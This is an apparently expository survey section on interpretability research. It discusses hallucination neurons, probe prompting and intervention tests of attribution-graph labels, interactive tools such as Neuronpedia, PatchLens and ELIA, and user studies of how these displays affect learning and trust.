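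In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) identified hallucination neurons separately in six subject areas, including law, science and finance. Within a subject, the neurons predicted hallucinations with an average AUROC of 0.783, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then changed the neurons' activity in three models, using 200 new questions per subject. Fully silencing the neurons raised the hallucination rate by only 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling their activity lowered it by 0.06 points.

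Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that these neurons are markers of hallucination but that changing them is not enough to control it, perhaps because many other neurons contribute to the same behaviour. Their measure may have missed small effects because the models used greedy decoding, so a change in log-odds counted only if it altered the chosen tokens. A dose-response curve of the log-odds could show whether the neurons have no effect or one too small to change the answer.

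The same kind of neuron may still influence other behaviours. Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of their neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often models accepted false premises, followed misleading context, gave in to a user's doubts or complied with harmful requests. All four behaviours tended to become more frequent as the factor increased, although some curves dipped at intermediate values. This doesn't contradict the later result, because the two teams measured different behaviours.

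On an attribution graph, a marker would typically be an active node with only weak paths to the output. If removing it had almost no effect, the result would confirm the graph's prediction. The mistake would be to read a label such as "hallucination" as a claim about what the node causes.

### Checking labels by changing the prompt

Researchers can test a label without changing any activations, by checking whether it still fits when the prompt changes. Probe prompting, a method first posted in November 2025, does this systematically. In the current version, *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), a language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, such as "A state in the United States is Texas" for the Dallas prompt. Birardi and Paulo then record where each feature is most active.

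One feature was most active on the word "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, so it looked like a detector for that word. On the new prompts it responded to "is", "the" and "as", most strongly just before "capital", which suggests that it helps the model say "capital". The method then uses fixed rules to sort the features into roles and group those with the same role and name. For the Dallas prompt, it placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, whereas a published human annotation covered only 21 features in five groups.

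Probe prompting can correct a label that fits only one prompt, but a consistent response to "Texas" is only a correlation, so Birardi and Paulo also tested their groups by intervention. They suppressed the features for one entity, amplified those for another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let attention change in response to the intervention, so the test's setup did not guarantee the direct effects.

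The swaps produced the intended capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of US states. Random sets with the same number of features in each layer succeeded for only 0.7%. Success rates in the other three subjects were 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. These are best-case figures, because Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups for each pair and searched for a better dose when the first one failed. The random sets also had a dose search, so that doesn't explain their lower success rate. Most successful doses were close to 2.4 or 6.9. Weaker doses could leave the original answer unchanged, and stronger ones sometimes disrupted the text.

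### When an edit works for the wrong reason

Suppressing the original answer is weak evidence for a circuit, and producing a particular new answer is a much more demanding test. In three of Birardi and Paulo's four subjects, the random sets of features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they rarely produced the intended new one. A researcher who measured only the fall in the original answer's logit would have preferred the random features.

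Even that may not confirm the path in the graph. Amplifying features that promote "Austin" can make the model say "Austin" whether or not it normally identifies Texas first. The swaps could include such features, so their success is stronger evidence for the labels than for the two-step explanation. Swapping only the Texas features for California ones, as in the Dallas experiments, tests the path better. One could then repeat that swap while holding the features that promote each city at their original values. If the path runs through those features, most of the effect should disappear.

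A circuit can also appear to succeed because of how the connections outside it are handled. *FlyHack* (2026) searched models of a fly's visual system for small sets of connections that could reproduce the response to moving patterns with all other connections disabled. When the disabled connections carried their average signal from the same video clip, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The averages had supplied information about the clip. When the disabled connections carried zero instead, the same kind of search found no sufficient set of up to 60 connections. In a language model, a researcher can test for this fault by checking whether the nodes left in the circuit connect the prompt to the answer.

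## Interactive tools and what people learn from them

A printed heatmap or circuit graph shows only what its author chose to include. In an interactive version, readers can restore hidden nodes, look up what a feature responds to, and run some of the tests from the previous section without writing code. Interactivity could help readers check researchers' claims, but it could also make a doubtful explanation more convincing.

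Early dashboards such as LM-Debugger and Ecco offered separate views, for example scores for the influence of each input word or lists of the tokens that a component promotes. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) combined such views in a clickable map of the most important routes through a model.

Attribution graphs became available to the public in May 2025. Anthropic released software for making them, and Neuronpedia, an open platform for interpretability research, put a viewer online. Users can type in a prompt and get a graph within seconds, and they had made almost 5,000 by mid-June, according to Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025). Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs only partially reveal how a model reached its output.

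### How much to show at once

Hanna and colleagues describe the viewer's four panes. The first shows the pruned attribution graph. The second lists the nodes that contribute most to the selected node, and the nodes it contributes to. The third describes the selected feature, and the fourth holds a smaller graph that the user builds from the first one.

A control in the first pane sets the graph's pruning threshold, so readers can check whether a conclusion depends on it, which they can't do with a printed diagram. In the invented Dallas graph from earlier, raising the threshold from 90% to 95% would reveal the error term that contributes to the "Texas" feature.

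Long prompts are harder to display because they have more tokens and more active features. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) introduced graphs for the model Qwen3-4B with a limit of 64 tokens, fewer than many paragraphs contain. For graphs of more than 16 tokens, an "Expand" switch spaces the tokens out and lets the user scroll sideways.

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested a web application with a circuit graph, heatmaps of each input word's influence, and a map of the kinds of task a prompt resembles. Their 18 participants were computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models. In interviews, the students often said the main circuit graph was overwhelming, even though it had been pruned, but they praised a smaller view of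 local pathways. They still rated the circuit page significantly higher than the heatmap page.

One solution is to start with a simple view and reveal more on request. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach, known as progressive disclosure, for users with different levels of expertise. But a local view can hide a parallel path. Someone who opened only the "sport" path in the Michael Jordan graph would miss the path that starts from his name. Displaying the share of influence that lies outside the current view would at least warn users that something is missing.

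Newcomers can also find heatmaps hard to interpret. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B in a programming notebook. Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and participants struggled to connect the heatmap with the residual stream. Each cell in PatchLens therefore shows the word or word fragment that the lens ranks first, and arrows between cells trace the residual stream from layer to layer.

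The grid fits only 8 to 12 layers on the screen, while Llama-3.1-405B has 126. Users can collapse groups of layers or show only every second or third layer, but they may then miss a token that ranks first only in the hidden layers. Two of the ten people who tested an early version found it crowded, but the team kept the grid dense because users need to see many layers at once to follow how a prediction develops.

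### What a click reveals

Clicking a feature in the Neuronpedia viewer shows its strongest inputs and outputs, texts that activate it, and the tokens it most promotes or suppresses. A user could trace the Dallas prompt by selecting the output "Austin", clicking one of its strongest inputs, reading that feature's example texts, and continuing backwards to "Dallas". According to the instructions for Hanna and colleagues' software, Ctrl+click pins a node to the smaller graph, and holding G while clicking several nodes groups them into a supernode. Users can then label the group.

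The usual way to choose example texts for a feature is to run the model over a large dataset, sort the feature's activity into ranges from weak to strong, and show random texts from each range. Examples where the feature is most active tend to be the easiest to interpret. But if the feature is only weakly active on the current prompt, examples from a similar range better show what it is doing there.

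Hovering over a feature brings up a short label written by a language model. Lin changed the labelling method because the old one relied mainly on the tokens where a feature was most active, and so missed features that predict the *next* token. One feature was most active just before the number 8. The old method labelled it "citation numbers", even when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the label. The new method also gives the labelling model the tokens that follow and the tokens the feature promotes, and it produced "say 8". Lin warns that the new method may miss subtle patterns across longer texts, although he had not found an example.

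Automatic labels can still mislead, as Anthropic's small test on similar-looking features showed. Users also read a hover label first, so it can influence how they interpret the example texts. Showing the texts first, or marking the label clearly as automatic, might reduce this effect.

Language models can also do the grouping. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) describes a method that found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas example, on 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. The method can therefore find a group that researchers already expect, but only an intervention can show whether the model being studied uses it. The researchers also annotated 200 graphs of Wikipedia prompts and had a language model pick out those worth a person's time. Screening a fixed set lets researchers report how many graphs looked uninteresting, which they can't do with a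 handful of chosen case studies.

Sharing is one of the viewer's most useful functions for checking other people's work. The page's URL stores the pinned nodes, groups and labels, so a colleague who opens the link can inspect the features in a supernode, disagree with the grouping and look for paths the author left out. But the link doesn't record prompts the author tried and abandoned. Like published case studies, a collection of shared links may therefore give too favourable an impression of the method.

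Researchers can also upload graphs they made with other models, transcoders or methods. Neuronpedia checks the file's format, which does not test the graph's faithfulness, and then displays it with the same controls as any other graph. In graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features, Neuronpedia draws those features as triangles, which can help users tell them apart from other kinds of node.

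Clicking a cell in PatchLens lists the ten tokens that the lens ranks highest there. The tool also highlights the cells that could have supplied information to the selected cell, which are those in earlier layers at the same or earlier positions, and dims unrelated cells. This is an effective way to teach the rule that information never flows backwards through the text. But the highlighted region has the same shape for every prompt, so it doesn't show which of those cells actually supplied information.

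### Changing the model

The most exact control is a typed value. In the software by Hanna and colleagues, a user specifies a layer, a token position, a feature number and the activity the feature should have. Another researcher can copy those numbers and repeat the intervention exactly, but choosing them requires some programming and a good idea of what a normal value is.

Neuronpedia added steering to its graph viewer in August 2025. Users can now pin a feature or supernode, set a strength and see the new output. Lin demonstrated this on the Dallas prompt by suppressing two groups of features separately. The model output "Texas" with the "capital" group suppressed and "Albany", the capital of New York, with the "Texas" group suppressed. Users can also steer with features that are not in the graph, such as one for California.

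Lin regards the two suppressions as strong evidence for the circuit, but not proof. They are better evidence than a fall in the probability of "Austin" would be, because each intervention seems to have removed one part of the answer and left the other. General damage to the model would be unlikely to do that. However, the demonstration covers only one prompt in one model, and it doesn't show how the answer changes with the strength of the intervention.

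A slider would let users explore a range of intervention strengths, but they could easily stop at the first one that gives the answer they hoped for. A better tool would plot every strength the user tries on a dose-response curve, along with a measure of whether the text is still coherent. It should also state the unit of strength.

Neuronpedia's separate steering page lets users set the sampling temperature and random seed as well as the steering strength. If a user changes the strength without fixing the seed, the reply may differ only because the model sampled different words. Repeating the comparison with several seeds shows whether the difference is typical.

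In PatchLens, users intervene by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's at the same layer. A third grid then appears, with separate colours for the inserted activation, the cells that changed and the cells the patch did not reach. Users can read the same kind of tokens before and after the change, so they don't have to interpret a plot of logit differences.

Dragging in PatchLens always replaces the whole activation, so the tool can't produce a dose-response curve. It also allows only one patch at a time, so users can't look for backup components by changing two places together. Lincroft and colleagues turned down a request to allow several patches because they wanted to keep the idea of patching simple.

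It is hard to show a beginner that a patch had no effect. A researcher would learn something from such a result, but a beginner may think the prompt was bad or the tool was broken. One participant in the later study spent a long time on patching and still didn't think it had worked. The PatchLens tutorial avoids this by using prompts the team had already tested, so learners see mostly successful interventions at first. Unsuccessful ones would be easier to understand if the tool showed that the patch had run and gave the size of the change even when the top token stayed the same.

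Huang and colleagues describe TalkTuner, an interface that shows users the estimate of their demographic attributes encoded in a chatbot's activations and lets them change it. People who tried it reported a better experience and more transparency.

### Explaining the limits of a result

The output of an intervention rarely shows its limits. When a patch changes "Rome" to "Paris", for example, the screen looks the same whether the effect holds for one pair of prompts or for thousands. Lincroft and colleagues put explanations beside each view because they assume people won't remember a caveat they read earlier. Their ten early testers had heard an introduction to the logit lens and activation patching, but several didn't remember the difference between reading a state and changing it. The team acknowledges that the current version still only partly succeeds in stating what a single patch can't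 establish.

ELIA uses written explanations. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives a picture of the graph with a summary of the data behind it, and writes an account of what the picture shows. The same model then lists the factual claims in its own text. A program compares claims about numbers and connections with the data, and the model judges the more general ones. Eidt and Feldhus report that 45 of 46 claims about the main circuit graph passed, as did about 96% of claims in the two more detailed circuit views and 87 to 92% of those about the heatmaps. (Their text calls the circuit scores "uniformly perfect", which doesn't match these figures.)

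The automatic checks can catch a wrong number, but they are weaker for statements about what the model is doing. In one published example, a claim about early layers passed the check partly because it matched a general principle about what early layers do. Almost any graph would produce the same match, so it can't confirm an explanation of this particular graph.

The checks also compare the explanation with the graph, not with the language model the graph is meant to describe. ELIA's transcoder has only 512 features per layer and was trained for just 1,500 steps, so an explanation could describe the graph accurately and still describe the model poorly. Eidt and Feldhus partly address this by removing the features and paths in the graph, which changed the output much more than removing random ones. This supports the claim that those features matter, but not the names or roles the explanation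 gives them.

After using each page, the students answered three multiple-choice questions. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the explanations helped close the gap between experience levels, since experience had no significant correlation with the score (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23). With 18 people, however, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. No group used the application without explanations, so the study can't show how much they contributed, and the questions may simply have been easy. The study does show that students with little experience can answer questions about these pictures.

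### A comparison of two teaching tools

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with *Transformer Explainer* (2024), which runs a small GPT-2 model in the browser and animates its components. More than 490,000 people have used the tool. The comparison was demanding because an earlier study had found that people learned more from Transformer Explainer than from blog posts or videos.

The 61 participants had no formal background in AI. Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 32 to use PatchLens and 29 to use Transformer Explainer, and gave everyone a test and questionnaire immediately afterwards.

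| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average rating of own understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Different prompts run by the whole group | 211 | 27 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

PatchLens users answered 1.22 fewer questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. The interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that either tool taught more. It also doesn't show that the tools were equally good, because the interval includes a PatchLens disadvantage of about 2.2 questions, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect. The result is evidence against any large advantage for PatchLens.

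Participants took no test beforehand, so the groups may have differed in what they already knew. One question relied on the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial never taught. Without that question, the gap falls to 0.91 out of 12. It falls to 0.54 out of 13 if the analysis includes six people whom the researchers had excluded for reasons such as changing their answers to qualify for the study. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI at the start, but adjusting for this and one other difference between the groups left the gap almost unchanged, at 1.28. The Transformer Explainer group came out slightly ahead in every version of the analysis, but none was conclusive.

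The test also left out the main thing PatchLens adds, since none of its learning objectives concerned the logit lens or the meaning of a patch. To be fair to both groups, it covered only topics that either tool could teach, such as next-token prediction and the limits of a model's context. We therefore don't know whether PatchLens users could have explained what their own interventions showed.

The difference in prompts is much clearer. PatchLens users wrote 78 from scratch between them, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. This is partly because PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggests trying one's own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already on the screen, and nine of its users never ran another.

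Many of the new prompts were variations on the tutorial's examples. One example tests whether the model can remember a favourite colour from an earlier conversation, and a participant adapted it to ask for their mother's name. Fourteen people built their own arithmetic patterns. Varying a known example is a sensible first step in an experiment, but a count of prompts doesn't show whether people drew the right conclusions.

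Median mental demand was one point lower for PatchLens than for Transformer Explainer (p = 0.009). PatchLens users more often mentioned trouble with the controls (35% against 10%), while Transformer Explainer users more often mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge (45% against 10%). These percentages come from short written answers that two researchers often classified differently before discussing them. Both tools scored below the usual benchmark for acceptable usability. Because the difficulties were nearly complementary, a useful next study would test whether people learn more by using Transformer Explainer first and PatchLens second.

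### Displays of a chatbot's hidden traits

Other tools give ordinary users a reading from a model's activations without showing them layers or circuits. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write a system prompt (a chatbot's standing instructions) that would make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct provide emotional support. Before chatting with the model, about half of them saw a circular chart of its predicted traits, such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity.

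The researchers built a direction b for each trait by subtracting averages, as for a steering vector. They then measured how far the activation a at the end of the system prompt points along it:

score = (a · b) / ‖b‖

They tested the scores on prompts Claude had written to express each trait at five levels. The intended level explained 90% of the variance in the scores for the best-measured trait but only 34% for hallucination. Users could not tell from the chart that some readings were much less reliable than others.

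People liked the display, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. But the display had no significant effect on how many system prompts they wrote (an average of 1.64 with it and 1.58 without), the final personalities of their chatbots, or their confidence in predicting unintended behaviour.

Trust after the chat was higher in the group that saw the chart, at 5.60 compared with 5.13 out of 7 (p = 0.042). The evidence for the paper's conclusion that the chart increased trust is thin. That group had already reported slightly more trust before seeing the chart, and the *change* in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437). The p-value of 0.042 was also the only one below 0.05 among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers.

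Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of 15 traits. They generally expected more honesty and empathy, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. This suggests that people are too optimistic about their chatbots, but some of the gap may come from the scales. The researchers set the top of each scale using prompts meant to express the trait as strongly as possible, and a participant who predicts 9 out of 10 for empathy probably doesn't have such an extreme in mind.

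*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports a larger study with 246 people. One group saw no chart, another saw a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and the third saw a chart that changed after every message. After chatting for ten minutes, participants rated the chatbot on six traits. Those who saw either chart gave ratings about a third of a standard deviation closer to the average internal scores than those who saw none, and the changing chart did better than the fixed one by a similar amount. Over the study, only the people without a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the model.

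The last result is evidence that such displays don't always make people overconfident. The improvement in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the researchers measured it against the same scores that the charts displayed. They point out that users had to combine readings from the whole conversation rather than copy one. But someone who remembered the chart would do better on this measure even if the scores described the chatbot incorrectly.

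One participant ignored the changing chart and judged the chatbot from its replies, which seemed "very kind and empathetic". The internal empathy score was negative on every turn, so the study counted this person's rating as a large error. The chatbot's supportive tone may have been misleading, or the score may have been wrong. Independent ratings of the replies would help show which.

### Testing ideas and trusting pictures

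The best argument for interactive tools is that users can test ideas the designers never considered. In the PatchLens workshop, nine of the ten people who finished the exercise found signs of potentially interesting behaviour on their own prompts. One of them was looking for gender stereotypes and gave the model pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer chose "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The participant still couldn't see how to draw firm conclusions about the model from results like this.

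Others asked for a way to find out whether the model *used* what the lens displayed, which is the right question to ask of an observational picture. But people who can run an intervention won't necessarily design a good one. They need to choose suitable prompts, repeat the test and notice when it fails, and most of these tools help them less with these tasks than with the picture.

People may also trust a picture for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Several people at the workshop said they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with the organisers, not because of anything in its output. Karny and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased trust in an AI system even when they misrepresented how it worked. Huang and colleagues say that explanations have often had little effect on over-reliance, the tendency to accept a system's answers without checking them enough.

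Teaching people how a model works does not reliably help them judge its answers. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on a model's mechanism and limitations did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore correct ones more often. They also cite two studies in which lessons improved people's judgement of answers or made them check more, so the effect seems to depend on what is taught.

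In the PatchLens study, people's average rating of their own understanding exceeded their test accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for Transformer Explainer. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the researchers did not test the difference for individual topics and most topics had only one question. It also conflicts with the follow-up study of trait displays, where confidence rose only among people who saw no chart. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that interactive displays cause or prevent overconfidence.

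Requiring users to think before they see a result may help. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that interfaces designed to interrupt quick, automatic judgements can reduce over-reliance. A circuit viewer could ask users to predict the new answer, and whether its logit will rise or fall, before the "Steer" button becomes active. A record of these predictions would also make failures harder to forget.

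Most of the tools are for experts, but there is very little evidence about expert users. Huang and colleagues list 11 interfaces for looking inside models and consider only three suitable for the general public. The studies of PatchLens, ELIA and the trait displays recruited students and members of the public. The closest evidence on experts comes from a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, cited by Lincroft's team, in which data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much and used them for purposes the methods did not support. The study concerned older methods, but it is a reason to doubt that technical training is enough to prevent the problem.

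A similar study of circuit graphs would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could use a mix of real graphs and graphs with shuffled feature labels, without knowing which were which, to explain how the model reached each answer. They would then predict the results of interventions they had not seen. If they explained the shuffled graphs just as confidently, or predicted no better with the real ones, a plausible story about a graph would be poor evidence that the graph is right.
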